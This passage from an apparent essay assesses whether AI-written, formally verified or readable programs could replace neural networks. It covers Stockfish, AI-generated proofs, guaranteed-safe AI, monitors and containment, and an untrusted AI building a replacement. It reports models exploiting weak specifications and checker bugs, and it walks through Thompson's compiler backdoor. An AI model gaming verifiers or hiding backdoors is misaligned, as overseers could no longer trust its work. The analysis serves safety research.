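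The circuits can also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the same search to a nonsense task in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95 percent of the time, though the model had no reason to have learned such a rule. The circuit for a real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten parts. Drori blames the method of extracting circuits and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising.

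Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They removed a weight, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python test to pick out those places in new text. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". The tests worked reliably for 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6 percent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary ones. That is a large improvement, but it leaves at least 85 percent of the nonzero weights unexplained, and the tests describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

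Some of the benefit may be achievable with fewer resources. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many units can be active at once and finds that making the network moderately wider can compensate for extreme sparsity. All these models are still neural networks, so they could make the present paradigm safer without replacing it.

### Chess as a test case

A chess program such as Stockfish has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves, and the evaluation scores each position the search reaches. Until 2020, both were ordinary code. Experts wrote the evaluation using chess concepts, and developers tuned it by having versions of the program play each other. This readable program gained more than 700 rating points without growing much longer.

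In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that could do the evaluation instead. It was trained on the scores of millions of positions, and its design lets the computer update only part of it after each move. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the new version won 24,193 games against the old one, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. The network was one of the first anyone tried, and it put the new version about 90 rating points ahead.

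The developers kept the old evaluation for three years in case its ideas could improve the network or the search, but they never did. By 2023 it made up about a quarter of the code, and the program used it only for positions that were nearly decided, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Removing it lowered the program's rating by about two points, according to the developers' note in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). In the note, the developers call the handwritten evaluation probably the best of its class. But it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 250 points higher than an opponent should score about 81 percent.

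So readable code was enough to beat every human player, but not to keep up with a small network. The old Stockfish would be enough for a company that needed only a superhuman chess program people could inspect, but it would lose to a version with a network. The comparison doesn't show what language models could write, because people wrote the old evaluation, and they had far less time than a large team of AI programmers would.

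The network replaced only the part of the program that scores positions. Ordinary code still carries out the search, which can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Developers have also put some human design back into the network. In 2026, Stockfish 18 gave it extra inputs describing threats between pieces, and Stockfish 19 removed the redundant ones. The strongest chess program is a mixture of readable code and learned weights, and its developers keep changing how the work is divided between them.

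AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, is a more hopeful example. Researchers extracted chess concepts from its network that were new to human experts and taught them to grandmasters. So at least some superhuman knowledge comes in pieces small enough for a person to learn. But grandmasters still use their own judgement to recognise when a concept applies, and a program would need code for that judgement too.

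### Does the bitter lesson rule out readable programs?

Stockfish's change of evaluation fits a pattern that the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly try to build human knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat those systems. His examples included chess and Go. On this view, a program made of readable rules would be another attempt to build in knowledge by hand.

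Supporters of the constructability plan reply that the lesson favours computation and search, not neural networks as such. Their plan would use enormous amounts of both, with language models writing and testing far more code than people could. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the essay proves neural networks must win. But Sutton recommended learning as well as search, and learning improved Stockfish's evaluation of positions.

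Training also benefits from the small steps that Tegmark and Omohundro described, while a program search usually has to write and run a whole new version to test one edit. This difference hardly matters when a skill consists of a few good rules, as in Breakout, but when it consists of millions of small adjustments, finding a readable program could take far more computation than training the network did.

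## Can AI-written proofs make verified software cheap enough to replace the rest?

People can trust a program too long to read if a machine can check a proof about it, because they then need to understand only what the proof establishes. Until recently, these proofs took so much expert labour that very little software had them. Language models have made them much cheaper in little more than a year, though nearly all the proofs so far are about mathematics and ordinary software.

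### Specification, code, proof and checker

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of adding two binary numbers, each written as a string of bits with the smallest place first. In this notation, 110 stands for 1 + 2 = 3, and 101 stands for 1 + 4 = 5.

The specification requires that if a and b contain only zeros and ones, then so does add(a, b), and that:

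value(add(a, b)) = value(a) + value(b)

The code does the adding. It can work column by column, as children learn at school, writing a digit and carrying the rest. Given 110 and 101, this code produces 0001, which stands for 8.

The proof shows that the code meets the specification for every pair of strings. Suppose a column contains the digits x and y, and the column before it carries c. The code writes the digit s and carries c′, so that:

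x + y + c = s + 2c′

There are only eight combinations of x, y and c, and this holds for all of them. Now suppose the code is right about the remaining columns, whose values are X and Y. Those columns count double, so the whole output is worth:

s + 2(X + Y + c′) = (x + 2X) + (y + 2Y) + c

This is the correct total, so if the code is right for strings of one length, it is also right for strings one bit longer. It is clearly right for empty strings, so it is right for strings of every length. Testing can't establish this, because there are 2¹²⁸ pairs to try for 64-bit strings alone.

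A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. This is much easier than finding the proof, because whoever writes it has to choose each step from a vast number of possible ones, most of which don't lead to a proof, while the checker looks only at the steps it is given. De Moura, the creator of Lean, says in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a few thousand lines of code are enough for the core of a checker. Language models can make mistakes in a proof without doing any harm, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*.

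### The old cost and the vericoding benchmark

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 435 lines of C per person per year. At the same rate, the 100 million lines of code in the constructability plan would take about 230,000 person-years.

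Vericoding means having an AI write both the code and the proof for a given specification. Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, collected 12,504 specifications, then tested language models on the 10,868 that passed their quality checks. The model wrote the code and proof, received any error messages from the proof checker, and usually had five attempts. The researchers also looked for cheating, such as writing "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof.

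The models succeeded on 27 percent of the tasks in Lean, 44 percent in Verus and 82 percent in Dafny. Verus, which works with the programming language Rust, and Dafny leave much of the routine reasoning to automatic solvers, while Lean requires more of the steps to be written out. The sets of tasks weren't identical, so the three rates are only roughly comparable. On the easier job of verifying Dafny code that already exists, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year.

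Later results depend heavily on the kind of task. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) divided Lean proofs into smaller goals for a model to prove and repair separately. This raised the model's success rate on a pilot set of vericoding tasks from 46.2 to 69.2 percent without changing the model, but results were weak on tasks from a real cryptography library.

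Models do worst when they also have to write the specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 687 programming problems in Rust, GPT-5.5 completed the whole task 5.51 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 1.88 percent of the time with a single attempt at each problem. The study's own system reached 7.79 percent using Opus 4.7 and more attempts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current rates are probably higher. Claude has since proved things about software that millions of people use, which is better evidence than a set of exercises.

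### Converting zlib to Lean

Zlib is a compression library that a great many programs contain. De Moura describes how Claude, with very little human guidance and no special training in proofs, converted it from C to Lean:

1. Claude wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean.
2. The new version passed the original library's tests.
3. Claude proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original.
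4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one. This was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

The theorem in the third step says, for every compression level and any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Claude needed some size limit to finish its proof, but the limit has nothing to do with zlib. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed it.

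The theorem alone doesn't establish that the programs compress anything, because two programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The tests in the second step rule this out, so the proof and the tests are much more convincing together than either is alone.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break a verified Lean version of zlib by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random or altered inputs. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors, an excellent result for this kind of software. The attempt also found two bugs, both in places the proofs did not cover.

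### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the method on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software with automatically generated inputs.

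A fuzz test passes data to part of a library and watches for a crash. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude proved that the programs would pass on every input, not only those a fuzzer tried. The exact guarantee, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), is that a program started from any of 239 entry points, with any input under 64 megabytes, exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code).

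*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. A typical program had about 18,000 machine instructions and needed 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the library libexpat.

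Working on compiled code means nobody has to trust the compiler or rewrite the library in another language. This keeps switching easy, because a company can install a corrected version of the same library, whereas converting it to Lean might mean changing everything that depends on it.

But a program can avoid crashing and still be wrong. A library that reads documents would meet this specification if it reported that every document was empty. Anthropic and Theorem therefore tried stronger specifications. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how the standard interpreter, CPython, behaves. The researchers then ran 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters, and the results matched 99.95 percent of the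 time. The roughly 850 mismatches involved unusual cases that the researchers already knew about. Testing was still useful because a proof can't show that the formal description matches the real CPython.

The guarantees for the libraries also depend on a simplified model of the computer. They don't cover programs that do several things at once, code that a program loads as it runs, or faulty hardware. The model describes RISC-V processors, which are much less common than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. That limit may not last long, because eight days later *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported what is probably the first published proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux.

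Google DeepMind has proved something more ambitious about a smaller piece of software. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents verified the main cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to the machine instructions. However, the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

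### How large AI-written proofs have become

Mathematics shows how much proof AI can now produce. In 2026, Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and produced about six billion tokens. The researcher in charge gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to prove soon. Fermat's was the last one left on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems that people wanted computers to check, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard. Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a project to write such a proof.

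The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was even longer, at 17.4 million lines of Lean. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted it.

| Subject of the proof | Who wrote it | Lines of proof | Compared with seL4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| seL4 | People | 200,000 | 1 |
| Signal's main protections | AlphaProof Code | Over 3 million | Over 15 times |
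| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 13 million | 65 times |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude | 17.4 million | 87 times |
| 123 open-source libraries | Claude | About 180 million | 900 times |

Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI tends to write long-winded proofs. About 7 percent of the non-boilerplate part of the Fermat proof came from failed early attempts. Even so, the labour that made seL4 expensive is no longer the main obstacle.

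### A specification that misses the point

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs take little effort to produce, the bottleneck is deciding what to prove. Vempaty and colleagues give a simple example. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, so the checker accepts its proof even though the program returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

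They also show that a high success rate can mislead. Using an existing method, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for simple coding problems. The checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but only 5.3 percent of those included any statement about what the result should be, and only 1.9 percent referred to a condition defined in a separate specification. For most of the others, the checker had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would eventually stop. The method's instructions never asked for statements about the result, so the fault is in how people report success, and the low figures don't show that Claude can't write such statements.

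Specifications that look proper can also be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues' system links every proof to a named condition, but 11 to 15 percent of its verified Rust programs failed hidden tests.

Training can make this worse, because a model that learns from a proof checker will learn to satisfy the specification exactly as written. Tan rewarded a model whenever Dafny's checker accepted its work, and its score rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but much of the improvement came from exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the tasks that were easy to exploit, a new training method raised the score from 9.7 to only 31.1 percent.

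Good specifications can take a lot of work to write even when the experts agree on what they mean. Tan notes that a team of mathematicians once spent a month translating the statement of a single theorem into Lean, before anyone proved it. The projects on real software mostly avoided this work because the 123 libraries already had fuzz tests and zlib had a published standard. As another shortcut, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and proving that the fast one always gives the same answers. Theorem used a similar idea when it translated proofs from one system to another. According to Theorem's *lf-lean*, people define once how to produce the specification for any translation, and the work then goes 350 times faster than verification by hand.

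These shortcuts don't work for everything. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) compares a database to a car's engine, whose function engineers can define exactly, and a user interface to the car's seat, whose comfort no formula defines. Keles would like people to name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". That would have been useful for SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly. Its developers announced in 2025 that they were verifying the correctness of all its core components. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

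### Questions to ask about an AI-written proof

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard lists questions that people should ask before they believe that AI-written Lean code proves a theorem. He starts with whether the statement in Lean matches the one in ordinary language. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, where n is at least 3:

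aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless here because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made the theorem too easy would be much more dangerous.

An expert can spot this error in two lines, but many statements depend on long chains of definitions. The Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. A theorem that classifies the algebraic structures called finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that an AI proved it. This is reasonable evidence when mathematicians already know the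 theorem is true. It would be much weaker for a new piece of software, since there may be no independent reason to think that the correct specification is provable.

Sometimes the computer-checked statement is different from the one a reader would expect. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 38 of those files do not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that they did, but a reader who knew only that each paper came with computer-checked code could easily have assumed it.

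Buzzard also asks whether the code compiles. When he tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own computer, it ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking a proof is far easier than finding it, but checking a very large one can still take more computing power than most people have at home.

Reviewers also need to check what the proof assumes, since an extra assumption could make a hard theorem trivial. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Using a program called a comparator, Anthropic confirmed that the theorem was the same as the one in Lean's standard library.

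All these checks rely on the proof checker. In August 2026, de Moura published an account of a soundness bug in Lean, a fault that can let a checker accept a proof of something false. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one false theorem could be used to prove any specification. A person is unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident, but an AI that tries millions of proofs might, especially if its training rewards accepted proofs. The best defence is to run several independent checkers, as people did for the Riemann hypothesis, because the checkers are unlikely to share a fault.

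Bugs can also occur below the level of the proof. One of the bugs in the zlib experiment was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need when they run, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. A proof therefore moves people's trust from a large program to a specification, a model of the computer and a checker, which should be worthwhile as long as these are much simpler than the program.

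### What verified software would replace

AI-written proofs could probably make verification affordable for a large share of the software that most needs it, including cryptography, compression and code that reads untrusted files. What this software has to do is fairly stable and often set out in a published standard. However, *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* notes that organisations might not use verified code even when it exists, and that COBOL and other old languages may lack the mathematical definitions that proofs about source code need. Proofs about compiled code partly avoid both problems, since the organisation can keep its existing program.

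However, all of this is conventional software, and none of the 123 libraries does a job that a company would otherwise train a neural network to do. Verified code around a network can make an AI system safer. For example, a verified operating system can keep the network away from private files. But a proof that a computer multiplies a network's weights correctly would not show that the network gives good medical advice, and it is much harder to specify what a general AI system should do.

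The proof, the last step of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, now looks affordable wherever people can write the specification. Cheap proofs don't make it easier to turn what a network has learned into a program, and they give companies another reason to train large neural networks, because those networks write the proofs.

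## Can the behaviour of a general AI system be specified and proved?

A program that sorts a list is easy to specify. The output must contain the same items as the input, and no item may be smaller than the one before it. Both conditions concern only the program's input and output, so a proof doesn't have to cover anything outside the computer.

Specifying that an AI assistant does no harm is much harder, because the harm happens after the assistant responds and outside the system itself. The same advice about a medicine could cure one patient and poison another. A proof would need a formal definition of harm and a formal model of how the assistant's outputs affect people. Nobody has these for a general assistant, but engineers have workable versions for some narrow machines.

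### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a framework for such proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed to it. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the changes that are acceptable
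- a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

The evidence can be a proof that the system never breaks the specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it will.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can read makes a weak world model, while a causal model that experts have fully audited makes a strong one. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of what people want in every situation. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read.

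The AI can remain an unreadable neural network as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification. Replacing the network with verified code, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, is only one option within the framework.

### A controller for a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Nora Ammann, 2026), the thesis of a UK research programme, mentions a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. A simplified version of this example, with invented numbers, shows how the three parts fit together.

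Suppose the network controls large batteries that keep the grid's frequency near 50 hertz. When people use more power than the grid supplies, the frequency falls and the batteries must release power. Let x be the difference from 50 hertz. The world model is:

next x = x + u + d

Here u is the network's correction, and d is the effect of everything else, such as people switching on kettles. The model assumes that d is always between −0.1 and 0.1. The specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

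Now suppose the verifier shows that, for every x in this range, the network's correction cancels between 40 and 60 percent of the difference. At most 60 percent remains, so at the next step the difference can be no larger than:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4

Therefore, if the frequency starts within the limits, it stays within them at every later step, for any sequence of disturbances that the model allows.

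A real grid has too many interacting parts for such a short argument. Ammann suggests having AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system settles, like the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction. In the simple grid, the size of x is such a quantity, because it shrinks at every step until it is no more than 0.25.

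Engineers can also avoid proving anything about the network by using it as the main controller alongside a monitor and a backup, a design Ammann describes. In the example, the monitor would check each correction before the batteries carried it out. If the correction could take the frequency outside the limits, a simple backup program would cancel half the difference instead. Only the monitor and the backup would need proofs, so engineers could install a better network without new ones.

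But the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is and how much the specification covers. If a large power station failed and d reached 0.3, the difference could grow to 0.6, and the proof would still be correct because it applies only to smaller values of d. The specification also doesn't require customers to keep their power, so a controller that could disconnect them might keep the frequency perfect by cutting off a hospital.

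Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for mistakes in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose an insulin pump makes a decision every five minutes, and ε is one in 10,000. The guarantee holds for a day with a probability of at least 97 percent, but for 30 days that lower bound falls to 42 percent. The true probability could be much higher, but the proof doesn't establish that.

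| | Sorting program | Grid controller | General assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | None needed | How the frequency responds to supply and demand | Everyone and everything its outputs might affect |
| Specification | The same items, in order | The frequency stays within limits | No harm |
| What a proof would cover | Every list | Every disturbance that the model allows | Nobody can yet write the theorem |

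### What ARIA's programme has produced

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade others to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that could verify the AI's safety.

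ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects that the agency funded to develop languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Nine more teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning.

ARIA cancelled that £18 million award in November 2025. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the skills the award was meant to fund.

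ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get a similar model without one. Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

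The programme now concentrates on tools for formal proof and on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann describes a plan for teams to work in eight-week sprints, with independent experts attacking the results of each sprint.

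As of December 2026, ARIA had reported no finished system with a guarantee about the physical world. The most concrete application it describes is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes involved. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA changed course because AI was advancing so quickly, so the change is only weak evidence that physical guarantees are impossible. But the programme is no longer carrying out its original test of the idea, and has moved towards software, where specifications are easier to write.

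### Proving things about a neural network

In the grid example, the verifier had to prove something about the network's corrections. Most proofs about neural networks concern robustness. A network that recognises road signs is robust around a particular photograph if its answer stays the same under every change to the pixels up to a certain size.

The simplest method works with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, a unit with weights of 2 and −1 produces 1 when its inputs are 3 and 5. If each input can vary by 0.1 up or down, the result is between 0.7 and 1.3. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues to the output. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is higher than the highest possible score for any other sign, the network is robust around that photograph.

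The ranges tend to get too wide because this method discards information about how the numbers are related. If a later unit subtracts the result from an exact copy of that result, the answer must be 0, but the method gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Better tools divide the problem into cases, such as whether a unit's sum is positive or negative. Each division can double the number of cases, so 100 divisions could produce 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

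Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round. The organisers run every tool on standard hardware to measure its speed and how well it handles larger problems. Language models are much harder to verify. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully. He also warns that a proof is irrelevant if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact.

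Robustness is also a very limited property, because it doesn't require the network's answers to be correct. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is still robust if it makes the same mistake when the pixels change slightly.

### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studied one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. Running such a network on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. The network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it. A proof can use this to compare how much attention the numbers in each pair attract, and 64 numbers form only 2,016 pairs.

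A program can take a neural network's weights and a proposed explanation of the network, and calculate the worst accuracy consistent with them. This proves a minimum for the network's accuracy. A shorter proof usually gives a lower minimum, but a better explanation allows a proof to be both short and informative. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a way to judge explanations. They test faithfulness more strictly than checking whether a program and a network agree on a sample of inputs.

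The main obstacle is the part of the weights that the explanation leaves out. If 100 errors of 0.01 each have random signs, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up to 1. These allowances can grow from one step to the next until the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical errors instead, but that would give up the certainty of a proof.

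Later researchers proved similar results for a transformer that does modular addition (addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock) and for networks that do related algebra. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people had done by hand, as the main bottleneck for larger models. It explores using a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's internal activity as a combination of simpler features, but the descriptions became less accurate in deeper layers. AI can probably do much of the proof writing, given how much Claude has proved about ordinary software. It would still need an explanation of the network accurate enough to keep the leftover errors small.

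So far, these proofs cover small networks that each do one precisely defined task. There is no equivalent for a language model's behaviour in conversation, where people don't agree on a formal definition of the right answer.

### Is the hard part outside the proof?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) uses a Mars landing to show how little of a real problem a proof may cover. Engineers used formal verification to check that bugs would not make the Perseverance rover's landing software fail. But one analysis attributes only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, and the proof could not reduce the rest.

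Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe. Dickson points out that in 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand for such proofs to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

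Dalrymple and colleagues offer a narrower guarantee, that a machine cannot make certain known pathogens. Engineers could specify this with a list of forbidden DNA sequences, which is much more like specifying a sorting program. The guarantee would be useful, but a dangerous sequence missing from the list could still get through.

They also reply that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include uncertainty about what a person will do by allowing for a range of actions, just as the grid model allows any disturbance up to 0.1. The system must then be safe for every action in that range. This is a good answer when the range is small, but when people could do almost anything with an assistant's advice, hardly any useful advice would be provably safe.

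Their other reply is less convincing. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans that threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. But a dangerous AI might need only one plan that works, whereas a proof has to cover everything the system might do. The AI's own model of the world could also be as unreadable as the rest of the AI.

The specification can also be unreadable. Suppose a robot must never run over a dog. The best available definition of what a dog looks like to a camera is a trained neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications to include such networks, but people then have to trust more weights that they can't read. A simpler substitute, such as the number of injuries people report, may fail once a powerful system tries to minimise it, because the system could lower the number by discouraging reports instead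 of preventing injuries.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' medical example, the specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body. A doctor could understand the goal from these descriptions, but a proof checker couldn't use them, so much work remains.

An AI could write the formal version, but people would then have to trust that it had understood what they wanted. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also criticise specifications and find cases where two versions differ. For the grid, it might find that one version allows the controller to cut off a hospital and the other doesn't. People could settle that case without reading either version in full. However, this method would miss any mistake that both versions share.

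There may also be limits in principle. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent under its strict definitions. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if it is assumed to be safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. A system that sometimes fell short of human ability could still be extremely useful, so the result matters less in practice.

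The defenders' best examples concern containment and hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or have a remote off switch. Engineers can specify these properties without defining harm in general. One precedent is HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Ammann reports that expert attackers could not break its verified flight-control software, including the software for a helicopter that carried people.

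Even these guarantees depend on the physical machine. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the underlying hardware. Dickson adds that a buyer would need thorough inspections to know that a particular machine matches the one in the proof. Containment also can't make an assistant's answers safe, since the barrier has to let them through for the assistant to be useful. The same barrier can surround a neural network or a readable program, so it gives a company no reason to replace one with the other.

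## Can people trust a replacement built by a system they do not trust?

The only system able to build a replacement is the unreadable network that people want to replace. That network might make mistakes that nobody notices. Training might also have given it goals that its developers never intended, and it might build a replacement that serves those goals. If people must trust the network before they can trust what it builds, they gain very little by replacing the network.

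Programmers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks could write code.

### How to hide a fault in a compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which the computer runs. The C compiler for the Unix operating system is itself written in C, so programmers need an existing compiler to produce the next one. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explains in three stages how to hide a fault in this cycle.

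1. Write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Programmers have long set each other this puzzle, and a solution can carry any amount of extra code along with it.
2. Add a fact to the compiler, then delete it from the source. Thompson's example is the symbol \v, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. The old compiler rejects source code that contains \v, so a programmer writes the number 11 instead, compiles the source and installs the result. The programmer can then change the 11 to \v, because the installed compiler now supplies the number. The source no longer mentions 11, but each compiler passes it on to the next.
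3. Do the same with something harmful. Thompson added code that detected Unix's login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password he knew. A second addition detected the compiler's own source and put both additions back. He compiled all this, installed the result and deleted the additions from the source.

Anyone who then read the source code of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, and recompiling it would not remove the fault. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Accounts differ on whether anybody caught his own version. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, somebody did, but only because a bug added one byte to the compiler each time it compiled itself.

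An AI that builds the replacement may also supply tools such as the compiler. People could then audit every line of the replacement's source code and still run a different program, because the compiler could change what the code does.

### Checking one compiler with another

Programmers now have a good answer to Thompson. David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*, describes a test that uses a second compiler to check the first. In the simplest case, compiler A was made by compiling its own source code, and the test works as follows:

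1. Compile A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, B, contains different machine instructions from A, but it should behave as A's source says.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

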